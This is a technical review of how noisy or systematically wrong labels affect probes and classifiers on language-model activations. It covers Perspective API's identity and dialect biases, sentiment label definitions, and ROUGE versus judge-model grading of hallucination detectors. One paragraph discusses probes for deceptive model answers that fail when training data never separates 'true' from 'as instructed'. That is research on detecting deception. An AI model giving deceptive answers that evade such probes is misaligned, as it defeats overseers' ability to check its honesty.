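Class-conditional noise is less of a problem for ranking. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits Menon and colleagues (2015) with showing that the classifier with the best AUROC on corrupted labels also has the best AUROC on clean ones. According to *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021), maximising AUROC doesn't require knowing the label error rates, whereas minimising classification error requires knowing both those rates and the share of positives in the test data.

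The difference comes from the threshold. Let $\eta$ be the true probability that a text is toxic given its activations, $\rho_0$ the chance that the labeler flags a harmless text, and $\rho_1$ the chance that it misses a toxic one. The probability of a toxic label is then

$$\tilde{\eta} = \rho_0 + (1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1)\,\eta$$

As long as the error rates $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ sum to less than 1, $\tilde{\eta}$ rises with $\eta$, so label errors preserve the order of the texts but can shift the correct threshold. If the labeler flags 20% of harmless texts and misses no harmful ones, $\tilde{\eta}$ reaches one half when $\eta$ is only 0.375, and a probe with the usual threshold of one half flags too many texts. When the two error rates are equal, one half remains the right threshold.

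For errors that depend on the example, the guarantees are weaker. Van Rooyen and colleagues give a bound for training methods that minimise a loss with the immunity described above, such as the plain count of errors. If the labeler's error rate stays below one half for every kind of example, the loss on clean labels can grow by at most a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - 2\sigma_{\max}}$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the highest error rate on any kind of example. In the toxicity example it is 0.4, so the factor is 5. If the best available probe made 2% errors, the one trained on the labeler's answers could make 10%. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves a similar result for AUROC, but for a restricted class of errors, roughly those that become more common as the true class becomes less certain. Errors triggered by an identity term needn't follow that pattern.

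These bounds fail when a labeler is wrong more than half the time on some recognisable kind of example, as the phrase list was on refusals with unlisted openings. The labels then train the probe towards the wrong answer on those examples, and more data of the same kind only increases its confidence in that answer.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes the limiting case, which it calls perfect aliasing. If the model gives the answer it was told to give in every training example, and that answer is always true, the labels "true" and "as instructed" are identical, so training on either produces the same probe. On deceptive examples the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them sum to 1. To fix this, the training data must include examples where the two labels differ.

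### What agreement with a noisy labeler means

The test labels usually come from the same labeler as the training labels, so the score measures agreement. Suppose the labeler is 90% accurate on a yes-or-no concept and the probe agrees with it on 95% of the test examples. Out of 100 examples, the labeler is wrong on 10 and the probe disagrees with it on 5. Let $d$ be the number of those disagreements that fall on the labeler's errors. There are only two possible answers, so the probe is right in those $d$ cases. Its own mistakes are the labeler's errors that it repeats plus the correct labels that it rejects:

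$$(10 - d) + (5 - d) = 15 - 2d$$

Since $d$ can range from 0 to 5, the probe makes between 5 and 15 mistakes, and its true accuracy lies between 85% and 95%. It also repeats at least 5 of the labeler's 10 errors. A perfect probe would disagree with the labeler on all 10, so its agreement would be only 90%. In general, for labeler accuracy $a$ and agreement $g$, true accuracy lies between $|a + g - 1|$ and $1 - |a - g|$.

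*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) makes the same argument about human labels and gives an example in which a classifier's true accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. Researchers could narrow the range by assuming that the classifier's errors are unrelated to the labeler's, but the paper warns that this assumption is generally unsafe. It can't be true in the example with 95% agreement, because a probe with unrelated errors would agree with a 90% accurate labeler at most 90% of the time.

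Abdelwahab and colleagues' democracy probe agreed with GPT-4o on 96% of test sentences, and GPT-4o had matched the human annotator on 92% of the hand-labelled sentences. If GPT-4o was also 92% accurate on the test sentences, the probe's true accuracy would be between 88% and 96%, and it would repeat at least half of GPT-4o's errors. GPT-4o may have been more accurate on the final sentences, though, because the team kept only pairs with opposite labels.

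Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, measured how far such scores can mislead. They tested detectors that judge whether a model's answer is faithful to the documents it received. These detectors are not probes, but the same arithmetic applies. The team scored each detector against careful human labels, labels from a judge model that was 74.9% accurate, and human labels with 15% flipped at random.

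| Detector | Human labels | Judge's labels | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same judge with three examples added to its prompt | 73.8% | 93.0% | 65.6% |
| A fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 72.7% | 68.5% | 60.5% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several sampled answers | 75.7% | 74.7% | 57.8% |

The judge's labels make a detector closely related to the judge look 19 points better than it is. Based on the figures, this detector seems to repeat nearly nine tenths of the judge's errors. SelfCheckGPT is the most accurate of the three detectors, but under the judge's labels it appears to be 18 points behind. Flipping labels at random instead lowers every score.

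AUROC has the same problem. If the test errors depend only on the true class, and $A$ is the true AUROC, the measured value is

$$\tilde{A} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (p - q)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

This pulls every probe's AUROC towards 0.5 but doesn't change their ranking. Systematic errors can give the wrong probe a higher score. In the toxicity example without scatter, a probe that reads only toxicity has an AUROC of 0.917 against the labeler's answers. A probe that also ranks harmless texts with an identity term above other harmless texts gets 0.969, although both probes have a true AUROC of 1.

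Missed positives are especially harmful when a researcher sets the threshold to allow very few false alarms. Suppose 2% of the texts labelled negative are really positive, missed at random, and only 1% of the labelled negatives may raise an alarm. Even a perfect probe could then catch at most half of the true positives, because it would flag the mislabelled ones at the same rate. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught only 43% of positives at the 1% limit. They had removed unclear cases, but a small share of missed positives among the rest could account for part of this low rate.

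### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test on language-model activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites activations as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at once, and people can interpret many of them. The team expected probes built on these features to work better with bad data, because wrong labels would be less likely to produce odd combinations of features.

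One study trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, using 113 yes-or-no datasets with topics ranging from spam to whether a headline made the front page. To test the effect of label noise, it randomly flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels, in 11 steps, and kept the test labels clean. It compared logistic regression on ordinary activations with logistic regression on 128 features from a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder probe did not do meaningfully better on average at any noise level, and the result was the same on Llama-3.1-8B. Because all the flips were random, the experiment doesn't show whether such features protect a probe from systematic errors.

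The same study also found naturally occurring label errors in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels on 1,000 sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues trained several probes on the original labels and tested them on the disputed sentences, treating the vote as correct. A single autoencoder feature did best, and logistic regression on ordinary activations did considerably worse than a probe on 128 features. Probes with more freedom to fit the labels seem to have learned more of the dataset's errors. But the vote can also be wrong, and the team selected the single feature after noticing that it responded to ungrammatical text.

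Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, come closest to testing the algebra directly. They computed difference-of-means directions for six behaviours, such as power-seeking, in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They were studying steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its output, but they also measured the directions themselves. They corrupted up to 40% of 800 training pairs.

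Swapping the positive and negative examples in some pairs made the direction much shorter but barely turned it, as the formula predicts. Replacing pairs with examples of a different behaviour tilted it towards that behaviour. Geometry may explain why the effects on steering were mostly small up to 10–20% corruption. If the other behaviour's direction is equally long and at right angles to the original, replacing 20% of the pairs turns the result by 14 degrees, and replacing 40% turns it by 34. Replaced pairs affect the averages as systematic label errors do, by adding examples that share an unwanted feature, although they aren't quite wrong labels.

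Random label errors can greatly reduce a probe's accuracy when training examples are scarce. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?*, trained linear probes on the image features of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, using 16 images per class. On a dataset of pet breeds, accuracy fell from 74.8% with clean labels to 64.1% with 12.5% random errors and 36.6% with 50%. Even at 50%, the correct label was by far the most common one in each class, so it would have been clear with unlimited data.

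Most comparisons of random and patterned label errors fine-tune a whole model instead of training a probe. Fine-tuning changes the model's activations, which a probe leaves unchanged, so the results don't transfer directly to probes. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), flipping 40% of sentiment labels cut one small model's accuracy from 94% to 58%. That drop may include damage to the model's representations.

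Label errors that follow a pattern usually appear to do more harm than random ones. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022) reports that BERT, an older language model, lost only about 10% in accuracy when 70% of the labels were randomly wrong, but up to 35% when automatic labeling rules produced 50% wrong labels. The two results come from different datasets, and the second is in Hausa, a language with far less training text, so the type of error explains only part of the gap.

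Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, kept the dataset fixed and fine-tuned a model that picks an answer from a list of options, such as the department that should handle a complaint. Replacing 20% of the labels with random wrong options lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Replacing 20% with the option most easily confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. Each figure comes from a single run. Both kinds of error are class-conditional, because the wrong option depends only on the right one. So with more than two classes, class-conditional errors can do more harm when they concentrate on one wrong answer than when they are spread across several. An independent language model disagreed with the test labels on 3.5% of items, and in about half of its disagreements on multiple-choice items it chose the easily confused option, which suggests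 that real errors by language models have this pattern.

Chen and colleagues found a smaller difference between kinds of label error. They fine-tuned a hallucination detector on labels with random flips, on labels with errors copied from individual annotators, and on a judge model's labels. Random flips left accuracy at 73%, about the same as with clean labels, while the other two kinds lowered it to between 68% and 70%. But all the noisy versions had similar F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, with no significant difference.

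None of these experiments trains probes on language-model activations with random and feature-dependent label errors at the same rate. Such a test would be easy to run. Researchers could take a dataset with exact labels, flip some negatives at random in one copy and the same number of negatives containing a chosen word in another, then compare probes trained on each copy using clean test labels. The comparison would have to treat texts with and without the word separately, because overall accuracy can hide the effect. In the toxicity example with the 1-unit shift, true accuracy is 84% with either kind of error.

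## Whose definition of toxicity or sentiment does a probe learn?

Real toxicity classifiers do flag harmless texts for mentioning a social group, and the one researchers have relied on most is Jigsaw's Perspective API. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 83 mainly evaluate Perspective itself and 18 critique it. The results of the other 140 depend on what Perspective counts as toxic, because 61 use it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure toxicity in online discussions, and 29 to filter training data.

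### Two definitions under one name

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make people leave a discussion. A comment has to meet both conditions. But according to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions for annotators let them mark a comment as toxic if it met either one. With $R$ for "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable" and $L$ for "likely to make people leave", the two rules are

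$$\text{public definition: } R \land L \qquad\qquad \text{annotation rule: } R \lor L$$

Every comment that is toxic under the public definition is also toxic under the annotation rule, so the mismatch can only add toxic labels. It adds them to comments with exactly one of the two properties, such as friends swearing at each other or a polite lecture that makes people leave. These labels are systematic errors under the public definition, and annotators who follow their instructions perfectly will make all of them.

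The second condition is also doubtful as a property of text, because the same comment may drive one reader away and keep another reading. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on those feeds, and a finding that toxic conversations on Twitter tend to grow larger than others.

Perspective scores a text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. It also scores only the first 501 characters, a limit that Jigsaw's published documentation doesn't mention. If an insult comes in the third paragraph of a long comment, the label describes only the opening. A probe that averages activations over the whole comment might detect the insult and be penalized for it, much as the AlphaZero probe was when it accounted for a queen capture that Stockfish's formula ignored.

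### Errors on identity terms, dialect and slurs

A simple way to find a classifier's biases is to change a word or phrase and compare the scores. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh et al., 2021) did this with sentences relevant to India. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) compared scores for African-American English phrases that speakers of the dialect understand as harmless with scores for general American equivalents.

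| Text | Perspective's score | Comparison text | Perspective's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a Tamilian!" | 0.74 | "You are a Californian!" | 0.17 |
| A prayer for suffering "muslims" | 0.67 | The same prayer for suffering "people" | 0.36 |
| "I saw his ass yesterday." | 0.95 | "I saw him yesterday." | 0.06 |
| A friendly greeting with a reclaimed slur | 0.90 | "What's up, bro!" | 0.07 |
| "Let it go!" after an abusive Hindi word | 0.10 | "Let it go!" after the English equivalent | 0.97 |

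These pairs are illustrations, picked because the gap is large. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tested Perspective more systematically on 3,728 short English texts, most of them built from templates. At least four out of five annotators had confirmed each text's label. The study used Perspective's "identity attack" score, which is closer to hate speech than the general toxicity score, and counted any text scoring above 50% as hateful.

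| Kind of text | Number of texts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All hateful texts | 2,563 | 89.5% |
| All harmless texts | 1,165 | 48.2% |
| Swearing without hate | 100 | 98.0% |
| Neutral statements that name a group | 126 | 84.1% |
| Positive statements about a group | 189 | 54.0% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 81 | 28.4% |
| Replies that quote hate to condemn it | 173 | 15.6% |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 133 | 3.8% |

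Perspective's score seems to be triggered by certain slurs and by a group's name close to strong language, whether or not the sentence attacks the group. A swear word alone doesn't trigger it. For three of the five reclaimed slurs, Perspective got every text wrong. The harmless texts were deliberately written to resemble hateful ones, so 48% isn't its accuracy on ordinary comments. For a probe, though, the pattern of errors matters more than the average, because Perspective was wrong more than half the time on three recognisable kinds of text, and the guarantees about learning from noisy labels don't apply to those.

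Jigsaw's own researchers traced one cause. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied classifiers trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to statements like "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In their test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training comments had the same share, the chance that a comment containing "gay" was toxic was

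$$\frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58$$

Those labels may all have been correct, but a classifier or a probe will still learn to treat the word as a sign of toxicity because the two are correlated in this collection. Checking the labels against gold labels would not reveal this problem. Jigsaw gave another example in a presentation, where a naively trained model gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a toxicity score of 0.82.

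Dixon and colleagues reduced the bias by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms. AUROC rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on template sentences about identity groups but barely changed on ordinary comments, from 0.960 to 0.959, so a normal held-out test would not have revealed the bias or the improvement.

Human labels are part of the problem with dialect. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled as hateful, offensive or neither. Among tweets not labelled "offensive", it flagged 46% of those in African-American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on the African-American English tweets, at 94% against 88%. The 46% and 94% figures can both be true only if crowdworkers had labelled at least 87% of the African-American English tweets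 offensive, which left few that the classifier could wrongly flag as offensive.

Sap and colleagues then asked crowdworkers whether tweets could be offensive to anyone, and varied what the workers knew. For tweets in African-American English, 42.5% of the answers were "yes" when workers saw only the text, 33.1% when they also learned the likely dialect, and 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. When workers saw only the text and had to say whether it offended them personally, 26.9% of the answers were "yes". Three quarters of the workers were white, so a different pool might have given different figures. Under Jigsaw's definition, as Dixon and colleagues word it, toxicity depends on whether a comment would make "you" leave, so it also depends on who the annotators are.

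*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists three possible sources of identity bias: who writes the comments, who labels them, and how they are selected for labelling. Outsiders can't tell these sources apart in Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw never documented who the annotators were or how they worked.

Outsiders can't always tell which scores are errors. Ghosh and colleagues inserted words into 33 template sentences, grouped the words by their effect on Perspective's score, and had 25 people in each country rate words for offensiveness. In India, raters found the words that raised the score, such as "muslim" and "feminist", no more offensive than words that did not change it, which confirmed that Perspective was scoring them too high. In Nigeria, raters found the words that raised the score, which also included "feminist", more offensive than those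 that did not change it. A researcher who corrected Perspective's labels by intuition would have got some of the Nigerian ones wrong.

### A labeler that changes and then disappears

RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers use it to test how readily a language model produces toxic text. Its published labels are Perspective scores from before September 2020. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the same texts for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). With a cut-off of 0.5, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

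Retraining changed the order of the scores at least a little, as well as lowering them overall, since 232 prompts rose above the cut-off while others fell below it. For a probe trained on these prompts, about one label in ten, including nearly half of the original positives, depends on when someone ran the labeler. The later labels may well be better, since Jigsaw retrains Perspective partly to remove biases, but we can't tell from the counts.

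The cut-off matters even more. In the rescored data, 25% of the full sentences score at least 0.5, and 5% score at least 0.75. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw normalises scores against a set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, so a score of 0.7 doesn't correspond to any rate of toxicity in a real collection. Researchers choose different cut-offs and often don't report them.

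Mixing versions of Perspective can also distort comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark, scored each language model's outputs with Perspective when the model was added, and kept those scores. In April 2023, when HELM had been running for about six months, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which changed the ranks of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place (first is least toxic), although its share of toxic outputs fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%.

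Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and offers no help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so that later researchers can at least look up those scores.

Stockfish 8 is older than Perspective, but it still runs, so Sandmann and colleagues could use its evaluation terms in 2025. Anyone who doubts its king-safety term can move a pawn and see how the label changes. Nobody will be able to test Perspective this way after December. An archive holds scores for fixed texts, but comparing "Tamilian" with "Californian" requires scoring new sentences. Researchers also won't be able to label a new test set with the labeler that produced their training labels. This could change if Jigsaw releases the model's weights, as Hartmann and colleagues have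 asked it to.

### Toxicity probes trained on Jigsaw's comments

Jigsaw also published large sets of comments with human labels, which will outlast the API. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, trained probes on one with 561,808 comments. They needed a toxicity direction to track the effects of DPO, a fine-tuning method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies. For each of four models, they averaged the last layer's activations over all the tokens in a comment and trained a linear probe on 90% of the comments. Accuracy on the other 10% was 95.6% for GPT-2 Medium, 92.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, 96.1% for Gemma-2-2B and 91.0% for Mistral-7B.

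How good this accuracy is depends on how many of the comments were toxic. In Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia test set, a program that always answered "non-toxic" would be right 90.4% of the time. If the share of toxic comments were similar here, Mistral's probe would beat that program by less than one percentage point. Either AUROC or the share of toxic comments that the probe catches would be more informative.

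The probes did learn something related to toxicity. Yang and colleagues looked up which words in each model's vocabulary align best with the probe's direction, and for three of the models most were swear words. Llama's list was more mixed, with "en", "kommen" and "iyah" among the top six. But a probe for profanity would produce the same lists. Testing the probes on harmless swearing and on hostile statements without swear words would separate the two. HateCheck contains both kinds of example, including "[group] belong in a zoo" for the second. If a probe flags the harmless swearing but not the hostile statements, it has learned to detect profanity rather than toxicity.

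Because people labelled these comments, the probes don't copy Perspective's individual mistakes. But they inherit Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, and probably some of the association between identity terms and toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues argue that Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, also inherits Jigsaw's definition. According to its documentation, Detoxify scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

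Yang and colleagues' study uses three labelers for toxicity. Jigsaw's annotators labeled the comments for the probe. GPT-4o classified the words associated with a neuron as toxic or not, using a category that included sexual content as well as curses and slurs. Under that definition, a neuron can count as toxic because it promotes sexual vocabulary, even if the words aren't rude to anyone. Detoxify scored the models' outputs, including those the team had steered with the probe.

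There is also some evidence that "toxicity" isn't a single quantity inside GPT-2 Medium. Yang and colleagues took the 128 neurons most aligned with the probe and extracted the three main directions among them, which corresponded to strong curses, milder insults and sexual words. When they compared the model's neurons with these directions, 74.7% pointed towards at least one and away from another. The team kept the single probe because the three directions didn't yield coherent groups of neurons. But three unrelated signs would disagree 75% of the time by chance, since they all match in only two of eight combinations. So across the network, the three directions seem to have little to do with each other. Stockfish's "threats" was a similarly broad label, combining parts that the chess network may not combine in the same way.

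### What counts as positive or negative?

Sentiment labels can differ even though nearly everyone agrees that "dreadful" is a negative word. A label can describe the polarity of a word, the writer's attitude, or how well the events in a text turned out, and different labelers measure different ones.

A word-list scorer gives each listed word a number of points and adds up the points for the words in a text. Suppose "great" and "superb" count +1, "fail" and "dreadful" count −1, and all other words count 0.

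| Sentence | Word-list score | What the writer means |
|---|---|---|
| "You never fail." | −1 | Praise |
| "Great, another delay." | +1 | Complaint |
| "Superb acting, dreadful plot." | 0 | Mixed feelings |
| "The film lasts two hours." | 0 | No feeling either way |

A rule that reverses a word's points after "never" or "not" fixes the first sentence's score. Sarcasm is harder, because detecting it here requires knowing that people dislike delays. The mixed review gets the same score as the neutral statement, and changing the points can't fix that in general, because a total of zero can come from words with no points or from positive and negative points that cancel out.

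A trained classifier can learn to handle negation, and possibly some sarcasm, if its training data contain enough examples. But it can only output the labels it was trained on. If those were "positive" and "negative", it has to label a mixed review as one or the other. A prompted model has the same problem when the prompt offers no option for mixed feelings. A better model won't remove this error, because it comes from how the labels define sentiment.

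Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used several kinds of label in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. To find a sentiment direction, they filled a template for a short film review with an adjective and a verb that were either both positive ("incredible", "enjoyed") or both negative ("horrible", "hated"). The labels contain no errors, but the template excludes mixed reviews. Five methods gave similar directions in GPT-2 small's first layer, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. One of them used no labels and sorted the adjectives' activations into two clusters. The researchers had chosen adjectives that differed mainly in polarity, which helps explain why this method agreed with the others.

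The team tested whether the direction meant the same thing in ordinary text by prompting GPT-4 to label words from web pages as positive, neutral or negative, given a little context. Among words in the top and bottom 0.1% of activations, the direction's sign matched GPT-4's label for 78% to 89%, depending on the method. The team made only a cursory check of GPT-4's answers. The test also provides little evidence about the other 99.8% of words, most of which are neutral.

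The third source of labels was the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, in which people rated every phrase of 10,662 one-sentence film reviews. Tigges and colleagues reduced the ratings to positive and negative, then dropped the 17% of examples that Pythia-1.4b, the model they were testing, had misclassified. Ironic and mixed phrases were probably more common among the dropped examples. They then paired remaining phrases of opposite sentiment, replaced the model's activation along the sentiment direction for one phrase with its value for the other, and checked whether the model's classification flipped.

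| Method for finding the direction | Verdicts flipped, template reviews | Verdicts flipped, real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Training the direction to change the model's output | 100% | 53.5% |
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

The direction found on the template text therefore carries over to real reviews, but the two ordinary probing methods capture much less of what the model uses on those reviews. The template labels were exact, but the text was narrow, so they gave a clean direction for a narrow version of sentiment.

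A network can take account of negation that a word list misses. Tigges and colleagues wrote 27 examples such as "You never fail" and measured the sentiment activation on the negated word in GPT-2 small. In this small sample, the activation changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 78% to 100% of the examples, depending on the method. A word list marks "fail" as negative despite the negation, so a probe scored against the list would look best in the early layers and worse as the network took account of the context.

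They also found that the model collects the sentiment of a clause at punctuation marks. Removing the sentiment direction eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy on the Treebank, and nearly half of that loss came from removing it at commas. A word-by-word labeler would label every comma neutral and count the probe as wrong for finding sentiment there.

In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) used whole texts and a different definition of sentiment. They had GPT-4o invent events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time, and write up each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four audiences. This produced 3,536 texts about 221 events. The formal negative version of the restaurant story is a dry report that poor communication caused delays. It counts as negative because things went badly, although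 the writer shows hardly any feeling. Under a definition based on the reviewer's attitude, it could be neutral.

For each pair, Du and colleagues subtracted the activations of the negative text from those of the positive one. Call the difference $\Delta$, and let $B$ be the average difference over the training events, scaled to length 1. The share of a single pair's difference that lies along the common direction is

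$$\frac{(\Delta \cdot B)^2}{\lVert \Delta \rVert^2}$$

Averaged over many new events, the differences pointed almost exactly along $B$, with typical cosines of 0.95 to 0.98 in three models. For a single pair, $B$ typically accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length. Averaging cancels whatever varies from pair to pair. Some of the remainder was systematic, since after removing $B$ the team could still identify the tone of texts about new events 11 to 36 percentage points more accurately than a strict shuffled-label baseline. A sentiment direction can therefore be very stable and still leave out most of what distinguishes a particular positive text from its negative counterpart. GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test texts, so part of the stable direction may be its habitual wording for good and bad outcomes.

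### Putting the definition in a prompt

With a prompted model, the researcher writes the definition, which appears to solve the problem of the hidden construct. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two open classifiers for harmful text, take a written policy along with the text. Hartmann and colleagues count this as an improvement, but point out that whoever writes the prompt now chooses the definition, and that researchers track versions of prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its model. OpenAI's moderation service has a fixed list of 13 categories and a "latest" model that can change without notice, so it could drift as Perspective did. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using open models with fixed versions and fully disclosing the prompt and settings. Researchers could then rerun the labeler on new text years later, as they can rerun Stockfish 8 on new positions.

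Evidence on how well prompted models apply contested definitions is more limited than the evidence on Perspective. Abdelwahab and colleagues could compare GPT-4o with only one annotator on democracy. Du and colleagues had one person and GPT-4o mini check samples of the sentiment texts. The person found the intended sentiment in all 80 items, while GPT-4o mini rejected one of 40 in the tone sample and three of 40 in the audience sample. Both were given the intended outcome and only had to judge whether the text preserved it, which is easier than naming the sentiment unaided. Even with no errors in 80 items, the true error rate could be nearly 4%.

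These checks use clear cases that a model wrote on request. For a contested concept, Sap and colleagues' experiment suggests a more demanding comparison. Their crowdworkers answered differently depending on whether the question was about offending "you" or "anyone", and on what they knew about the author. A researcher could have a judge model label the same texts under each of these variations, then train a separate probe on each set of labels. If the probes disagree mostly on texts with dialect or reclaimed slurs, "toxicity direction" is too general a name for any of them.

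## What does a factual-correctness probe learn from automatic grading?

Factual correctness should be easier to label than toxicity, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a comment is toxic but not about the year *Pride and Prejudice* came out. Researchers need correctness labels to train and test detectors of hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. They usually ask a model thousands of questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and train a probe to predict the mark. The mark doesn't measure honesty, because a model can be sincerely wrong. Labels for lying must also account for what the model believes.

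### Ways to mark an answer

The simplest grader is string matching. It works well for multiple-choice questions, where a program compares the chosen letter with the key. For free text, exact matching rejects even correct answers if their wording differs from the reference answer. A looser rule that looks for the reference anywhere in the answer would accept "It certainly wasn't Paris" when the reference is "Paris".

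ROUGE, a family of word-overlap scores originally meant for summaries, gives partial credit. The version called ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. If that series has $\ell$ words, the answer $m$ and the reference $n$, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

The researcher then picks a cut-off score. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) followed earlier work in treating answers that scored below 0.3 as hallucinations. Three examples from the paper show how the formula works.

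| Reference | Model's answer | ROUGE-L | Label at 0.3 | Actually right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1813" | "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." | 0.15 | Wrong | Yes |
| "Relief" (a feature shown on a topographic map) | "Elevation" | 0 | Wrong | Yes |
| "24 episodes" | "23 episodes" | 0.50 | Right | No |

The first kind of error was the most common. When the reference is a single word, $\ell$ is at most 1, so every answer of six or more words scores below 0.3 regardless of its content.

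Learned similarity scores replace word matching with a trained model. BERTScore compares the vectors a language model assigns to the words of the two texts, and AlignScore estimates whether one text is consistent with the other. Both return a number, so they also need a cut-off.

A reference-based judge model reads the question, the reference answer and the answer to be graded, then returns a verdict. Janiak and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with three verdicts: correct, incorrect and refuse. Their prompt opens with an instruction to answer the question briefly and contains no instruction to grade, so only its four graded examples show that the task is grading.

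A judge model with web search looks for evidence itself, so it can grade long texts, which have no answer key.

### Word overlap and a judge model compared with people

Janiak and colleagues compared ROUGE and the judge on 200 answers that Mistral-7B had given to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. They deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed. Three volunteers marked each answer. Agreement with the volunteers' consensus was 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE.

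The paper doesn't define this measure, but its other figures fit Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each gave verdicts at random but at its usual rates. One can also calculate the counts from the published precision and recall.

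| Grader | Kappa | Same verdict as people | Wrong answers caught (of 70) | Right answers marked wrong (of 130) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 0.723 | 86.5% | 67 | 24 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.142 | 48.5% | 67 | 100 |

The two graders identified the same number of wrong answers, so the whole difference between them comes from right answers that ROUGE rejected. One passage of the paper describes ROUGE as having high precision and low recall, but the paper's own table shows the reverse. The volunteers' kappa with one another was 0.799, and the judge agreed with them nearly as well.

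The sample contains so many conflicts that neither percentage measures the grader's accuracy on ordinary answers. An appendix incorrectly describes all 200 answers as conflicts. If the two graders disagreed on every yes-or-no verdict, exactly one would be right each time, and their shares in the table would add up to 100%, which they don't.

The full dataset shows the same problem. ROUGE marked 7.8% of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open correct and the judge marked 39.0% correct, so ROUGE rejected at least four fifths of the answers that the judge accepted. Adding five sample answers to the prompt, most of them one or two words long, raised ROUGE's figure to 20.9%, while the judge's fell slightly to 35.8%. ROUGE's figure rose because Mistral had started answering in a format that ROUGE could recognise, not because Mistral had become more accurate.

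### Why answer length rivals the detectors

Janiak and colleagues then scored existing hallucination detectors against both sets of labels. Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's words were under the model. Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups them by meaning, and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Eigenscore compares the activations of several sampled answers, and eRank measures how many dimensions an answer's activations fill. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral on NQ-Open with no example answers in the prompt.

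| Detector | Against ROUGE labels | Against judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

The "45.9%" drop mentioned in the paper's abstract is perplexity's fall from 0.852 to 0.584, calculated as a share of the lower score. As a share of the original score, the drop is 31%. Perplexity's apparent advantage over guessing, which would score 0.5, shrank by about three quarters.

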